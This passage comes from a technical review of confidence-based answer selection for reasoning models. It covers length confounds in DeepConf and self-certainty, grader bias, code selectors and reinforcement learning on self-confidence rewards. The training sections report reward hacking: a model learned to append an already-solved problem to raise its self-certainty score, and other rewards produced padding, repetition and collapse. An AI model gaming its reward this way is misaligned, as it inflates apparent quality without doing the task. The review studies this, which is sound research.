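$$r_{pi}=(s_{pi}-\bar s_p)-b\,(\ell_{pi}-\bar\ell_p),$$

where the bars mark averages over the problem's chains and b is a single slope fitted to all problems together. The within-problem AUROC of $r$ is the length-removed AUROC.

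Here is an invented problem with four chains, in which the score drops by about one each time the length doubles.

| Chain | Tokens | Score | Score predicted from length | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1,000 | 12.25 | 12 | +0.25 |
| B, correct | 2,000 | 10.65 | 11 | −0.35 |
| C, wrong | 4,000 | 9.95 | 10 | −0.05 |
| D, wrong | 8,000 | 9.15 | 9 | +0.15 |

Both correct chains outscore both wrong ones, so the AUROC is 1. The remainder after removing length puts the correct chain ahead in only two of the four pairs, so the length-removed AUROC is 0.5. Length also ranks the chains perfectly, so the score is useful only to someone who doesn't already know the lengths.

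### The audit of DeepConf

Mallappa sampled 16 chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, for each of 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 problems from GSM8K. Each chain could have up to 8,192 tokens. The main score was lowest group confidence, the lowest average token confidence in any window of 2,048 tokens.

| Ranking rule | MATH500 | GSM8K |
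|---|---|---|
| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest group confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest group confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

On MATH500, length beat the confidence score by 0.130, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.257. On GSM8K the two were about equal. With length removed, both the confidence score and the mean confidence of the chain were at chance on both sets. Shorter windows helped on MATH500, where the best filter reached 0.684, but no filter beat length on either set.

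Part of the explanation is that a longer chain has more windows, and the lowest of many scores is usually lower than the lowest of a few. For example, the lower of two die rolls averages 2.5, and the lowest of ten averages 1.2.

Averaging over 2,048 tokens doesn't fully suppress this effect, because token confidence drifts slowly, staying high or low for long stretches. If the confidences of neighboring tokens were independent, their average would vary about 45 times less than a single token's confidence (the square root of 2,048), and the minimum would hardly change as the chain grew. But Mallappa split the variation in token confidence into slow and fast fluctuations and found that most of it was slow. A moving average smooths out fast changes and keeps slow ones, so a longer chain has more time to drift down to a low value.

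A test within single chains supports this explanation. Mallappa took chains of at least 6,144 tokens and computed the score on longer and longer beginnings of the same chain, which rules out differences between chains. As the beginning grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the score fell by 0.74 on MATH500 and by 0.40 on GSM8K. A fall could also mean that the model becomes less sure as it goes on, so two altered copies served as controls:

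- Shuffling the tokens keeps every confidence value but destroys the slow drift. The fall shrank to 0.15.
- Randomizing the timing of the fluctuations keeps the strength of the slow and fast ones. The fall was 1.10 on MATH500 and 0.75 on GSM8K, larger than in the real chains.

Slow drift alone can therefore produce a fall at least as large as the real one, even if the reasoning doesn't deteriorate.

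The mean doesn't have this built-in dependence. Among correct MATH500 chains, the rank correlation with length was −0.50 for lowest group confidence and only −0.08 for the mean. On GSM8K, however, the mean also had a correlation of −0.50, so longer chains did tend to have lower mean confidence. Taking the minimum can't be the cause there, because 75% of the answered GSM8K chains were shorter than one window, and for those the lowest group confidence is the mean. The drift mechanism thus explains the MATH500 result better than the GSM8K one.

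Average log-probability can favor long answers, while lowest group confidence favors short chains. This preference for short chains usually helps, because correct chains are usually shorter, but it would hurt on a problem where the correct solution needs a long derivation and the wrong chains stop early.

Mallappa also tried filtering chains before the vote, as DeepConf does. This made little difference to the final answers, but MATH500 left almost no room for improvement. A plain vote was correct on 92.0% of the problems, and only 92.5% had any correct chain, so perfect selection could have gained one problem out of 200. GSM8K left more room, since a plain vote was correct on 91.0% of the problems and 98.0% had a correct chain, yet no score gave a consistent gain. Filtered votes were correct on between 87.7% and 93.3% of the problems, depending on the score used and the share of chains kept.

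Stopping low-confidence chains early didn't help either. With half the compute needed to run all 16 MATH500 chains, sampling fewer chains gave 90.0% accuracy and the best confidence-based rule gave 88.4%. On GSM8K, all the methods were within 0.6 points of each other at intermediate amounts of compute.

One signal remained partly predictive after the effect of length was removed. Confidence fluctuated more rapidly from token to token in incorrect chains, and a score based on this fluctuation still had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both sets. Combining the score with length didn't improve on length alone.

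It is uncertain how far these findings generalize, because they come from one author and one small model. Only 31 of the MATH500 problems were mixed, and the 95% interval for the length-removed AUROC on that dataset runs from 0.372 to 0.607, so a useful signal is still possible. The GSM8K result is firmer, with 96 mixed problems and a narrower interval of 0.463 to 0.575. Fu and colleagues reported DeepConf's gains for much larger models on harder problems, and Mallappa doesn't claim that filtering fails there. The minimum should depend on length wherever confidence drifts slowly, but how much this matters for a large model would have to be measured separately.

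### Larger models and self-certainty

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication on larger models. It tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks covering mathematics, graduate-level science, general subjects and trivia. To control for length, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by token count, computed the AUROC within each group, and averaged the results.

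| Score | AUROC, all answers | Change after length matching |
|---|---|---|
| Length (shorter is better) | 0.686 | −0.162 |
| Self-certainty | 0.669 | −0.044 |
| DeepConf's mean confidence | 0.678 | −0.018 |
| Mean entropy | 0.673 | −0.015 |
| Highest entropy at any step | 0.677 | −0.050 |

Length alone was as good as the confidence scores before Braun and colleagues matched the answers by length. After matching, the averaged scores kept most of their value, so for these models confidence reflects more than length.

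This doesn't contradict the audit, because the two studies measured different things. Braun and colleagues left out lowest group confidence, which they regard as a tool for filtering chains. They also compared answers to different questions, so difficulty may account for some of what the scores kept after length matching. The highest single-step entropy lost about three times as much from that matching as the mean entropy did, which fits the explanation that an extreme depends on length more than an average does.

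The effect of length on self-certainty varied a great deal between models. Matching reduced its AUROC from 0.722 to 0.691 on Qwen3.5 and raised it slightly on Magistral, from 0.608 to 0.624. On Gemma 4 it fell from 0.678 to 0.561, losing about two thirds of its advantage over chance. DeepConf's mean confidence, the same average restricted to the 20 most probable tokens, fell only from 0.703 to 0.656 on Gemma 4. Self-certainty's extra dependence on length seems to come from the very unlikely tokens, which DeepConf excludes, although nobody has tested this directly.

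Kang and colleagues claimed that length doesn't bias self-certainty and that a model can't raise it with meaningless reasoning. Braun and colleagues ran the kind of experiment needed to test the second claim. They asked Gemma 4 24 short factual questions, such as what color snow is, and recorded its answers. Then they inserted a count from 1 upward, up to 20,000 tokens long, as the model's reasoning and checked that the model would still give the same answer.

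The counting added no information, but it moved every averaged score, including self-certainty, toward the value for the counting text. Counting is highly predictable, so the longer the model counted, the more certain its answers looked. The test was artificial, with forced filler on twenty-four easy questions. It shows that padding can raise self-certainty, but not how often models pad their reasoning without being told to.

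### What removing length takes away

An objection to the length-removed AUROC is that length carries real information. A model that struggles with a problem may write more and also be less sure at each step, so subtracting everything that length predicts also removes part of what the confidence score correctly measured. A length-removed AUROC of 0.5 means only that the score adds nothing to length, and the score may still measure confidence.

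In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025), Devic, Peale and colleagues make the best case for length as a confidence signal. They tested four reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, all derived from Qwen2.5, on ten datasets. On average, the AUROC for length was within two or three points (on a scale of 100) of the AUROC for asking the model how confident it was. They recommend length as a standard baseline because it takes no extra computation and doesn't require changing the prompt.

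For one of the models, OpenThinker2-32B, length had an average AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.744 for the probability of the whole sequence. The probability of a sequence depends heavily on its length, which helps explain why the gap is small.

Devic and colleagues then checked two ways the signal could be spurious. One was that length might only reflect how hard a problem is, so they grouped 10,000 mathematics problems by difficulty, as rated by another language model. Length still separated correct from incorrect answers better than chance at every difficulty level, though less well on the hardest problems. Problems at the same level can still differ in difficulty, so Mallappa's comparison within single problems is stronger evidence on this point.

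The other possible cause was GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for training reasoning models. It divides each answer's reward signal by the answer's length, so longer wrong answers get a smaller penalty per token, which could train models to make their wrong answers long. Devic and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with and without the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with it and to 0.591 without it. Both gains are small, but they suggest that the division isn't the cause. Devic and colleagues instead link length to the number of words such as "maybe", where the model is especially uncertain about the next token.

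Length does even better in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), in which eight open models each answered 1,171 problems eight times. The AUROC of length reached 0.965 on AMC, a set of American competition problems, and ranged from 0.838 to 0.929 on MATH500, but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. The highest MATH500 value came from Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training. This counts against the view of Devic and colleagues that reasoning training is what makes length informative. Althoubi attributes the lower multiple-choice values to the answer format, since replies to multiple-choice questions vary much less in length than solutions to open-ended mathematics.

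These figures appear to pool answers to different problems, so much of the 0.965 is probably because hard problems get long answers. Mallappa's within-problem figure of 0.715 is closer to what a selector could use, although it comes from a different model.

Length also transferred worst of the four signals. Althoubi found that length's AUROC was lower on the other four benchmarks combined than on MATH500 in all eight models, by between 0.079 and 0.220. Length had the largest drop in six models and was practically tied for the largest in the other two.

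However, AMC is one of those four benchmarks, and length did better there than anywhere else. About three quarters of the problems in the combined set are multiple choice, so the drop may have more to do with answer format than with unfamiliar material. Either way, a developer who finds short answers reliable in mathematics can't assume the same for other tasks. *SELFDOUBT*, which proposes a different measure of uncertainty, also describes length as inconsistent across models.

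A signal with a good AUROC may not improve a vote. Althoubi weighted each answer's vote by one of several signals, including length and log-probability, or by a learned combination of them. After correction for the number of tests, weighting was not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. The experiment didn't cover filtering, which is where Fu and colleagues found their gains.

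### When grading depends on length

All of these comparisons need a rule for grading answers as correct or incorrect, and that rule may also depend on length. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that grading mistakes unrelated to the confidence score pull its AUROC toward 0.5 without favoring any method. They also proved that if the mistakes and the score both depend on length, the AUROC is systematically too high or too low, and more data doesn't fix this.

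Suppose half of 100 short answers and half of 100 long answers are correct, so length has no connection with correctness. A grader then wrongly rejects 20 of the 50 correct long answers because their wording differs from the reference, leaving 50 short answers and 30 long ones accepted. Shortness now predicts the grades with an AUROC of about 0.60, although its AUROC for predicting actual correctness is 0.5. The same grading errors would inflate the AUROC of any confidence score that favors short answers.

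Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in practice when they compared eight uncertainty measures under seven graders, using four models and four question-answering datasets. Length looked competitive under graders based on word overlap, such as ROUGE-L F1, and under BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's internal representations. When another language model judged the answers, length ranked last. On 450 answers that were each rated by four people, the language-model judges' ratings matched the human ratings most closely, while ROUGE-L F1 was biased toward short answers.

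Althoubi argues that exact matching avoids the problem, because a grader that compares only the final number or option letter does not favor short answers. This is true for answers the grader can parse, but it marks the rest wrong. In the multiple-choice tests, the unparseable answers were systematically longer, especially for the Gemma models.

The token limit can also inflate length's apparent success on open-ended mathematics, because a chain that reaches the limit is very long and usually has no final answer. For Olmo-3-Think-7B on AMC, 9.6% of responses were wrong, and the grader couldn't extract an answer from more than a third of those. If these were included in the AUROC, part of length's success on AMC came from the limit itself. Mallappa left unfinished chains out of the AUROC for this reason. That removes the automatic advantage for short chains, but it also leaves the longest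 17.7% of the MATH500 chains out of the audit.

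## Fluency, format and hesitation: what confidence scores reward besides length

When Braun and colleagues matched answers by length, the averaged confidence scores kept most of their usefulness. Sound reasoning could explain some of what remained, but familiar wording and a standard answer format also make text easy to predict. Kim and Kim tried to separate these explanations by disrupting the connections between reasoning steps while keeping each sentence fluent. If a selector depends on whether one step follows from another, this disruption should make it choose worse answers.

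### Cutting the links between steps

Kim and Kim sampled ten answers per question at temperature 0.8 from Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. The questions came from two mathematics sets (MATH-500 and GSM8K) and three multiple-choice sets (GPQA-Diamond for science, LogiQA and AR-LSAT for logic). The selectors were average log-probability, entropy and self-certainty. The researchers split each answer into steps at punctuation marks and recomputed the scores in six ways:

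- Masking earlier steps: the scoring model reads each step with only the question before it.
- Hiding the question as well: the model reads each step entirely by itself.
- Small scorer: Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, computes the scores instead of the model that wrote the answers.
- Shuffling: the steps appear in random order.
- Paraphrasing: GPT-4o-mini rewrites each step separately in formal wording, keeping its mathematical content.
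- Truncation: only the beginning of each answer counts.

Write $s^k_l$ for token l of step k, and m for the number of tokens. Masking earlier steps changes the average log-probability from

$$\frac1m\sum_{k,l}\log p\big(s^k_l\mid x,\,s^1,\dots,s^{k-1},\,s^k_{<l}\big)\quad\text{to}\quad\frac1m\sum_{k,l}\log p\big(s^k_l\mid x,\,s^k_{<l}\big).$$

The candidates' final answers stay the same throughout, so accuracy changes only if the selector picks a different candidate. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five benchmarks and three selectors, using figures from the first version of the paper.

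| Scores computed with | Qwen | Llama | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intact answer | 48.7% | 29.1% | 31.9% |
| Earlier steps masked | 49.4% | 28.7% | 31.9% |
| Earlier steps and question masked | 48.3% | 27.4% | 32.2% |
| The small scorer | 48.0% | 29.3% | 31.6% |
| Steps shuffled | 48.4% | 29.0% | 33.0% |

The figure for Phi's intact answers comes from the paper's tables on shuffling and the small scorer. The table on masking gives 38.8%, because four of its five results for Phi are identical to Qwen's, apparently through a copying error. Kim and Kim therefore discuss a loss of 6.9 points when Phi's earlier steps are hidden, but Phi's own results show no loss. With this correction, the average over the three models never falls by more than 0.6 points, which agrees with the paper's summary of a loss below 1%. Losses on single benchmarks were larger, reaching 3.9 points on GPQA-Diamond.

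Kim and Kim tested paraphrasing and truncation only on Qwen's answers to MATH-500. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, or one problem out of 500, when answers were selected by self-certainty or log-probability, and had no effect when they were selected by entropy. Truncation also made little difference, and selection by log-probability or entropy got slightly worse as the score covered more of the answer.

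These two tests are weak, though, because accuracy was already about 94%. Most questions probably had almost no wrong candidates, so nearly any selector would have done well. The paper also gives the truncation lengths in characters in one place and in tokens in another. Qwen's answers averaged about 22,000 characters, or perhaps 5,000 to 8,000 tokens, so a cutoff at 10,000 characters would remove more than half of a typical answer, while a cutoff at 10,000 tokens would remove nothing.

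### What the averages hide

Averaging over three selectors can hide large changes that cancel out. Llama's results on MATH-500 are an extreme case.

| Scores computed with | Self-certainty | Log-probability | Entropy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intact answer | 46.2% | 21.0% | 40.8% | 36.0% |
| Steps shuffled | 41.4% | 29.2% | 41.2% | 37.3% |
| The small scorer | 38.0% | 33.6% | 36.4% | 36.0% |

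With the small scorer, the mean is exactly the same as before, although self-certainty lost 8.2 points and log-probability gained 12.6. Log-probability did so badly on the intact answers that it was probably selecting degenerate text, and disrupting a score that selects bad answers can easily improve it. Self-certainty, the best of the three scores here, depended on something that both disruptions damaged.

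The first version also has a grading problem. It reports an accuracy of about 36% for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, but the revised version reports about 96% after regrading. Grading only 500 of the 1,319 questions and counting the rest as wrong would turn 96% into 36.4%, though this explanation is a guess. On AR-LSAT, where each question has five options, Qwen's original accuracy of about 22% was close to guessing. Regrading raised it to 85.7% with self-certainty. The revised version has regraded results in only some of its tables, and its text still quotes the old averages.

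Disruption lowers accuracy more in the regraded results. Shuffling the steps lowered self-certainty's accuracy on Llama's MATH-500 answers from 52.2% to 46.2%, and using the small scorer lowered its accuracy on Qwen's AR-LSAT answers from 85.7% to 75.2%. Across all models and benchmarks, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 57.3% with shuffled steps and to 56.2% with the small scorer.

A loss of one or two points matters more if the selector had gained little over a random choice. If a random choice were right 54% of the time, the small scorer would have removed about half of self-certainty's gain. Kim and Kim give a random-choice baseline only for Phi on GPQA-Diamond, where a random choice is right 23.9% of the time and the selectors reached 24.9% with intact answers. The selectors had only one point of gain to lose, so their stability there means very little.

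The design has another limit, which better grading wouldn't fix. Every disruption applies to all ten candidates, so the experiment tests whether their ranking changes, not whether confidence falls when reasoning becomes incoherent. Shuffling could lower every candidate's score sharply and still leave the same one ranked first. A direct test would mix intact and shuffled solutions in one set of candidates and count how often the selector picked a shuffled one.

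Kim and Kim conclude that confidence scores mainly capture local fluency and the prior likelihood of the text, but their experiments don't isolate fluency. Masking and shuffling leave the length of an answer unchanged, so any advantage for short answers remains after both. A wrong equation may also look improbable even without the steps before it. Paraphrasing is the only disruption that targets wording directly, and it hardly changed accuracy, although the high starting accuracy makes that result hard to interpret.

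The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that a candidate's top score is weak evidence that its argument is coherent, because these selectors can often choose almost as well without information about how the steps connect.

### The contrastive score

Kim and Kim also propose a selector that is meant to measure the connections themselves. It computes a confidence score R for the intact answer, computes the same score $\hat R$ with the connections cut, and subtracts part of the second from the first:

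$$R_{\text{causal}}(y)=R(y)-\alpha\,\hat R(y).$$

Here α = 0.5. The masked score should reflect how predictable each step is by itself, so the score left after subtracting it should better reflect what the earlier steps contribute.

In the first version of the paper, this contrastive score averaged 39.1% accuracy, compared with 38.7% for self-certainty. Kim and Kim also report that disruption consistently lowered its accuracy, which they take as a sign that it responds to coherent reasoning. The regraded results don't support either advantage over self-certainty. The table gives the means over the five benchmarks and three models.

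| Scores computed with | Self-certainty | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|
| The intact answer | 58.57% | 57.92% |
| Steps shuffled | 57.25% | 56.93% |
| The small scorer | 56.22% | 56.15% |

The contrastive score was slightly less accurate than self-certainty in all three conditions, but its accuracy fell less when Kim and Kim shuffled the steps or used the small scorer. In the earlier grading, accuracy barely changed for any α between 0.1 and 0.9, so the subtraction may have little effect on which candidate wins.

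The log-probability version also offers no protection against loops. Its subtraction measures how far earlier text helps to predict a step, and copying helps prediction more than logic does. Suppose that two steps have the same average token probability, 0.3, when scored without the earlier text. The first follows logically from earlier steps, which raises its probability to 0.5. The second repeats an earlier step word for word, which raises its probability to 0.95. With α = 0.5, the first step scores −0.09 and the copy scores 0.55.

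### Confidence drops at "Wait"

Reasoning models often write words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" when they go back over their own work. Mallappa measured token confidence around these reflection words in the chains used for the DeepConf audit. At the reflection word, confidence was about 1.3 standard deviations below the chain's mean on MATH500 and 1.0 below on GSM8K, and it took about 50 tokens to recover. The dip had the same shape in correct and incorrect chains.

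Incorrect chains contained more of these words than correct chains, with 6.7 per thousand tokens compared with 5.8 on MATH500, and 7.7 compared with 6.9 on GSM8K. The 95% interval for the difference starts at zero on MATH500 and at 0.4 on GSM8K, so the GSM8K result is firmer.

If confidence falls by 1.3 standard deviations at each reflection word and recovers linearly over 50 tokens, each word lowers the sum of the token confidences by about 32 standard deviations. By this rough estimate, six reflection words per thousand tokens lower a chain's mean confidence by about 0.2 standard deviations relative to a chain with none. The typical difference between correct and incorrect chains, 0.9 words per thousand tokens, lowers the mean by only 0.03 standard deviations.

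Choosing the most confident chain therefore seems to penalize visible reconsideration, although this is an inference that Mallappa didn't test. On average the penalty may help slightly, since wrong chains contain more hesitation. But suppose two chains contain the same algebra mistake. In one, the model writes "Wait", checks the line and corrects it, which lowers that chain's score. In the other, the model carries on, and the score doesn't drop at that point. Whether it drops later depends on whether the model has trouble continuing from the mistake. Because the dip looks the same in correct and incorrect chains, one can't tell from its shape whether the model was fixing an error or abandoning a good approach.

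The word "Wait" may not cause the whole dip. Token confidence depends on the distribution from which the model picks its next token, so low confidence at "Wait" partly means that probability was already spread over many possible tokens. Deleting the word would not necessarily restore the confidence. With log-probability, the word itself lowers the score, as the improbable first tokens did in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The dip may also differ in other models, since one that often writes "Wait" might assign it a high probability.

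The layout of an answer may also matter. Mallappa found that confidence rose and fell in a cycle of about 18 tokens, roughly the length of a short sentence or an equation step, and that this cycle was stronger in correct chains than in incorrect ones. Its strength distinguished the two with a within-problem AUROC of 0.64 on MATH500 and 0.57 on GSM8K. Mallappa suggests that correct chains may move through their steps at a steadier rhythm but didn't test this. If so, confidence may partly reflect how regularly a solution is laid out.

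### Programs

Among open-ended tasks, code has the best evidence because a program can take many forms but tests can still check it. In *SCATR*, Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers per problem from models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. They computed confidence from the ten most probable tokens at each step, using measures including DeepConf's token confidence, entropy and the gap between the top two probabilities. They then averaged these scores over the whole answer, its end or its least confident parts. In both code and mathematics, the results were close to those of random selection, and no method was consistently best.

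The confidence rules often failed to pick a correct program even when the samples included one. With OLMo-2-7B on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, at least one of the 16 sampled programs was correct for 73.4% of the problems, but the best rule picked a correct one for only 31.7%. This seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues, who reported that self-certainty gained three or four points on LiveCodeBench. But they used the whole vocabulary and 64 samples, and a gain of that size would still look close to random beside a gap of almost 42 points.

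Shyamal and colleagues' alternative is a small trained scorer, also called SCATR. It works as follows:

1. The language model answers a few hundred problems many times, and a program marks each answer right or wrong.
2. For each answer, the program saves the hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network, at the last token in the second-to-last layer.
3. A small neural network with a few million parameters learns to predict from this state whether the answer is right.
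4. For a new problem, the candidate with the highest predicted chance of being right wins.

The table compares SCATR with the confidence rule that did best on each test. The scorer was always trained on a different set of problems in the same subject.

| Model and test | Best confidence rule | SCATR | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, HumanEval (code) | 31.7% | 35.0% | 73.4% |
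| OLMo-2-7B, KodCode (code) | 27.0% | 33.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, KodCode (code) | 83.8% | 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME (mathematics) | 33.3% | 42.4% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME (mathematics) | 52.2% | 48.9% | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME (mathematics) | 93.3% | 89.8% | 97.8% |

SCATR beat the best confidence rule in all eight code tests, by 0.4 to 6.1 points. On AIME it lost to confidence with two of three models, so Shyamal and colleagues' claim that it consistently matches or improves on confidence is too strong. SCATR is itself a very small reward model, and it needs labeled answers and access to the generating model's internal states. Training the GPT-OSS-20B scorer on only a tenth of HumanEval, about 16 problems, reduced its accuracy on KodCode to 78.8%, below the best confidence rule.

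It's also unclear what the scorer learns. With GPT-OSS-20B on HumanEval, a scorer using states from about 15% of the way through the network reached 93.0%, almost the same as the 93.2% it reached with states from the second-to-last layer. Such early states may contain little about whether a program works, so the scorer could be using surface features such as length. Shyamal and colleagues don't compare the scorer with choosing the shortest program.

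### Chat and creative writing

No published study appears to have tested whether chat replies or creative writing chosen by confidence, including by self-certainty or DeepConf, are more templated, less diverse or more assertive than random samples from the same model. The first two are likely because text near the mode is generic. The dips in confidence at "Wait" suggest the third, since a reply that states its claims flatly avoids such hesitation.

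*ModeX* (2026), which proposes another way to choose among samples, comes closest to such a test. It includes perplexity and self-certainty as baselines for summarizing news articles. But it describes the self-certainty baseline as choosing the output with the lowest negative log-likelihood, which is a likelihood score. The comparison therefore may not test self-certainty as Kang and colleagues defined it.

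*LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) tests Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests to an assistant. When the model wrote a new response after reading several of its own, the new response usually had a higher average log-probability than one it had picked from the existing set. The paper cautions that likelihood alone isn't enough for choosing the best response, but it doesn't examine what style of response selecting by likelihood would favor.

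Selecting by confidence can do more harm in creative writing, because good stories contain more tokens that a model predicts with low confidence. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) measured the confidence of small Qwen2.5 models on stories that people had preferred in pairwise comparisons. About 6% of the predictions fell in the lowest confidence band, compared with 0.17% for general instructions and none for GSM8K. The study didn't use confidence to choose among stories, but if low-confidence passages are part of why people preferred these stories, choosing the most confident candidate would tend to reject stories like them.

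## What happens when a model is trained to raise its own confidence score

Choosing the most confident of n samples can't make any answer more than n times as likely, which limits how much harm a bad score can do. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because it uses the score as a reward and updates the model repeatedly. Each update changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable, and the next answers are sampled from the updated model. If a rare pattern becomes twice as common with each update, twenty updates make it about a million times as common. Long training runs therefore show what kind of text a score favors when very little limits its effect.

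These training results are a guide to which faults to look for in answers selected by best-of-n, but they don't prove what it would select or how often those faults would occur. Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, so every candidate is one of its ordinary answers, while a model trained for several hundred updates may write text that the original would almost never produce. In most of these experiments the scorer changes too, because the model in training computes its own scores. A score can then rise because the model has become surer of everything it writes, which can't happen when a fixed model ranks its own samples.

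### Self-certainty as the only reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced INTUITOR, which trains a model with self-certainty as its only reward. For each problem, the program samples seven answers and computes their self-certainty scores $u_1,\dots,u_7$. It then gives each answer an advantage, which says how strongly to reinforce or discourage it:

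$$A_i=\frac{u_i-\text{mean}(u)}{\text{std}(u)} .$$

Three answers with scores of 16.8, 17.0 and 17.2 would have advantages of −1, 0 and 1. The update makes the third more probable and the first less probable, even if all three are wrong. Best-of-n selection compares scores in the same way. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, weighted by β = 0.005, keeps the model from changing too fast.

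Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems and compared self-certainty with two other rewards, one for matching the known solution and one for matching the majority vote.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
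| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

In mathematics, the model trained to raise its self-certainty came within about three points of the model rewarded for correct answers. It did better than that model on code, although the training set contained no code. Its advantage on LiveCodeBench depended on the KL penalty, without which it scored 8.1%, lower than before training.

Some of the gains in mathematics probably come from learning to answer in the expected format. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but before training it produced repetitive nonsense when prompted in a chat format. A model doesn't learn school arithmetic in a few dozen updates from its own confidence, so it must already have had most of the ability.

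In the experiment closest to best-of-n, Zhao and colleagues used a fixed scorer, computing self-certainty with the original base model throughout rather than with the model in training. Around the hundredth update, the trained model began adding a second, already solved problem after its answer, which raised its score. Answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Kang and colleagues had claimed that padding can't inflate self-certainty. This result contradicts that claim more directly than the counting experiment on Gemma 4 did, because here the model learned to add the padding on its own.

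Padding of this kind also occurs without this training. Zhao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B, before any updates, would solve the given problem and then start an unrelated one. If a best-of-n sample contains such answers, selecting by self-certainty may well favor them, though nobody appears to have tested this.

When the model scored itself, this exploit didn't appear, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents reward hacking. Longer runs by other groups show that updating the scorer only delays reward hacking.

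### Rewards that shorten answers and rewards that lengthen them

Zhao and colleagues also tried likelihood as a reward. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on total log-probability, it soon wrote very short answers and its accuracy collapsed. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on average log-probability, wrote longer answers as its accuracy fell. The two runs used different models, so they don't isolate the effect of averaging, but the changes in length match what each formula favors when used to select answers.

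Minimizing entropy also gave poor results. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained with average negative entropy as its reward, ended up producing the same character whatever the prompt. Qwen2.5-3B reached about the same peak accuracy as with self-certainty, but over two passes through the training problems its accuracy declined steadily and its answers grew longer. The model trained on self-certainty stayed near its peak.

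He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with each of five rewards, and tuned the training settings separately for each reward.

- With sequence probability, which ranks answers exactly as total log-probability does, the model became confident and wrote overly brief answers.
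- With average log-probability or negative entropy, it padded its answers with repeated text.
- With self-certainty or majority vote, accuracy declined more slowly, and neither run collapsed within one pass through the problems.

He et al. call average log-probability "trajectory-level entropy". They describe it in one place as the log-probability of the whole sequence, but their formula divides by length. The repetition they observed is what one would expect from raising the average, not the total.

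They suggest, but don't test, that self-certainty declines slowly because it compares each next-token distribution with the uniform one, which is less aggressive than maximizing probability directly. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. The most stable settings they found lasted about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the problems.

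### Training as sharpening

He and colleagues explain both the early gains and the later collapse by sharpening: training on a model's own signals amplifies what the model already prefers. The argument starts from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If the reward for answer y is r(y) and the starting model gives it probability $\pi(y)$, the best possible model under the penalty is

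$$\pi^{*}(y)\;\propto\;\pi(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

Majority vote, for example, gives an answer a score of 1 if it agrees with the most common final answer and 0 otherwise. If the majority answer has a total probability of 0.40 and β is 1, the formula multiplies its odds by e, which raises its probability to 0.64. Repeating the update raises it to 0.83, and then 0.93. Real updates go only part of the way each time, but He and colleagues prove that the probability still converges to 1, whether or not the answer is correct, provided that each update raises the probability and the majority answer never changes.

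The same formula shows why total log-probability is dangerous. If the starting model does the scoring, then $r(y)=\log\pi(y)$ and

$$\pi^{*}(y)\;\propto\;\pi(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

Training thus raises every sequence probability to a power and rescales the results to add up to one. The invented model from earlier gives an empty answer with probability 0.001 and spreads the rest evenly over 10,000 equally good answers. Squaring the probabilities raises the empty answer's share from 0.1% to 1%. A power of three gives 9%, a power of four 50% and a power of five 91%. The share grows because the empty answer starts out about ten times as likely as any single good answer, and each increase of one in the power multiplies that ratio by about ten, until the empty answer is more likely than all the good answers combined.

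To see how much training corrects answers and how much it amplifies existing ones, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems, with average log-probability as the reward. After 100 rounds, the greedy answer had gone from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model's confidence rose but the correctness of its answer did not change.

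In another experiment, they picked 32 problems for which the majority answer was nearly always wrong and trained on majority vote, so that the model learned to repeat its own mistakes. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 and on another set of competition problems still rose. Gains in accuracy, including INTUITOR's, therefore don't show that the reward distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. The model may just learn to finish its answers and put them in the right format, or sharpening may help on other problems where its preferred answer was already right.

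The number of training problems also mattered. With majority vote and the same number of updates, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. He and colleagues think that a small set lets the model memorize particular answers without changing its general behavior.

### Programs that shrink

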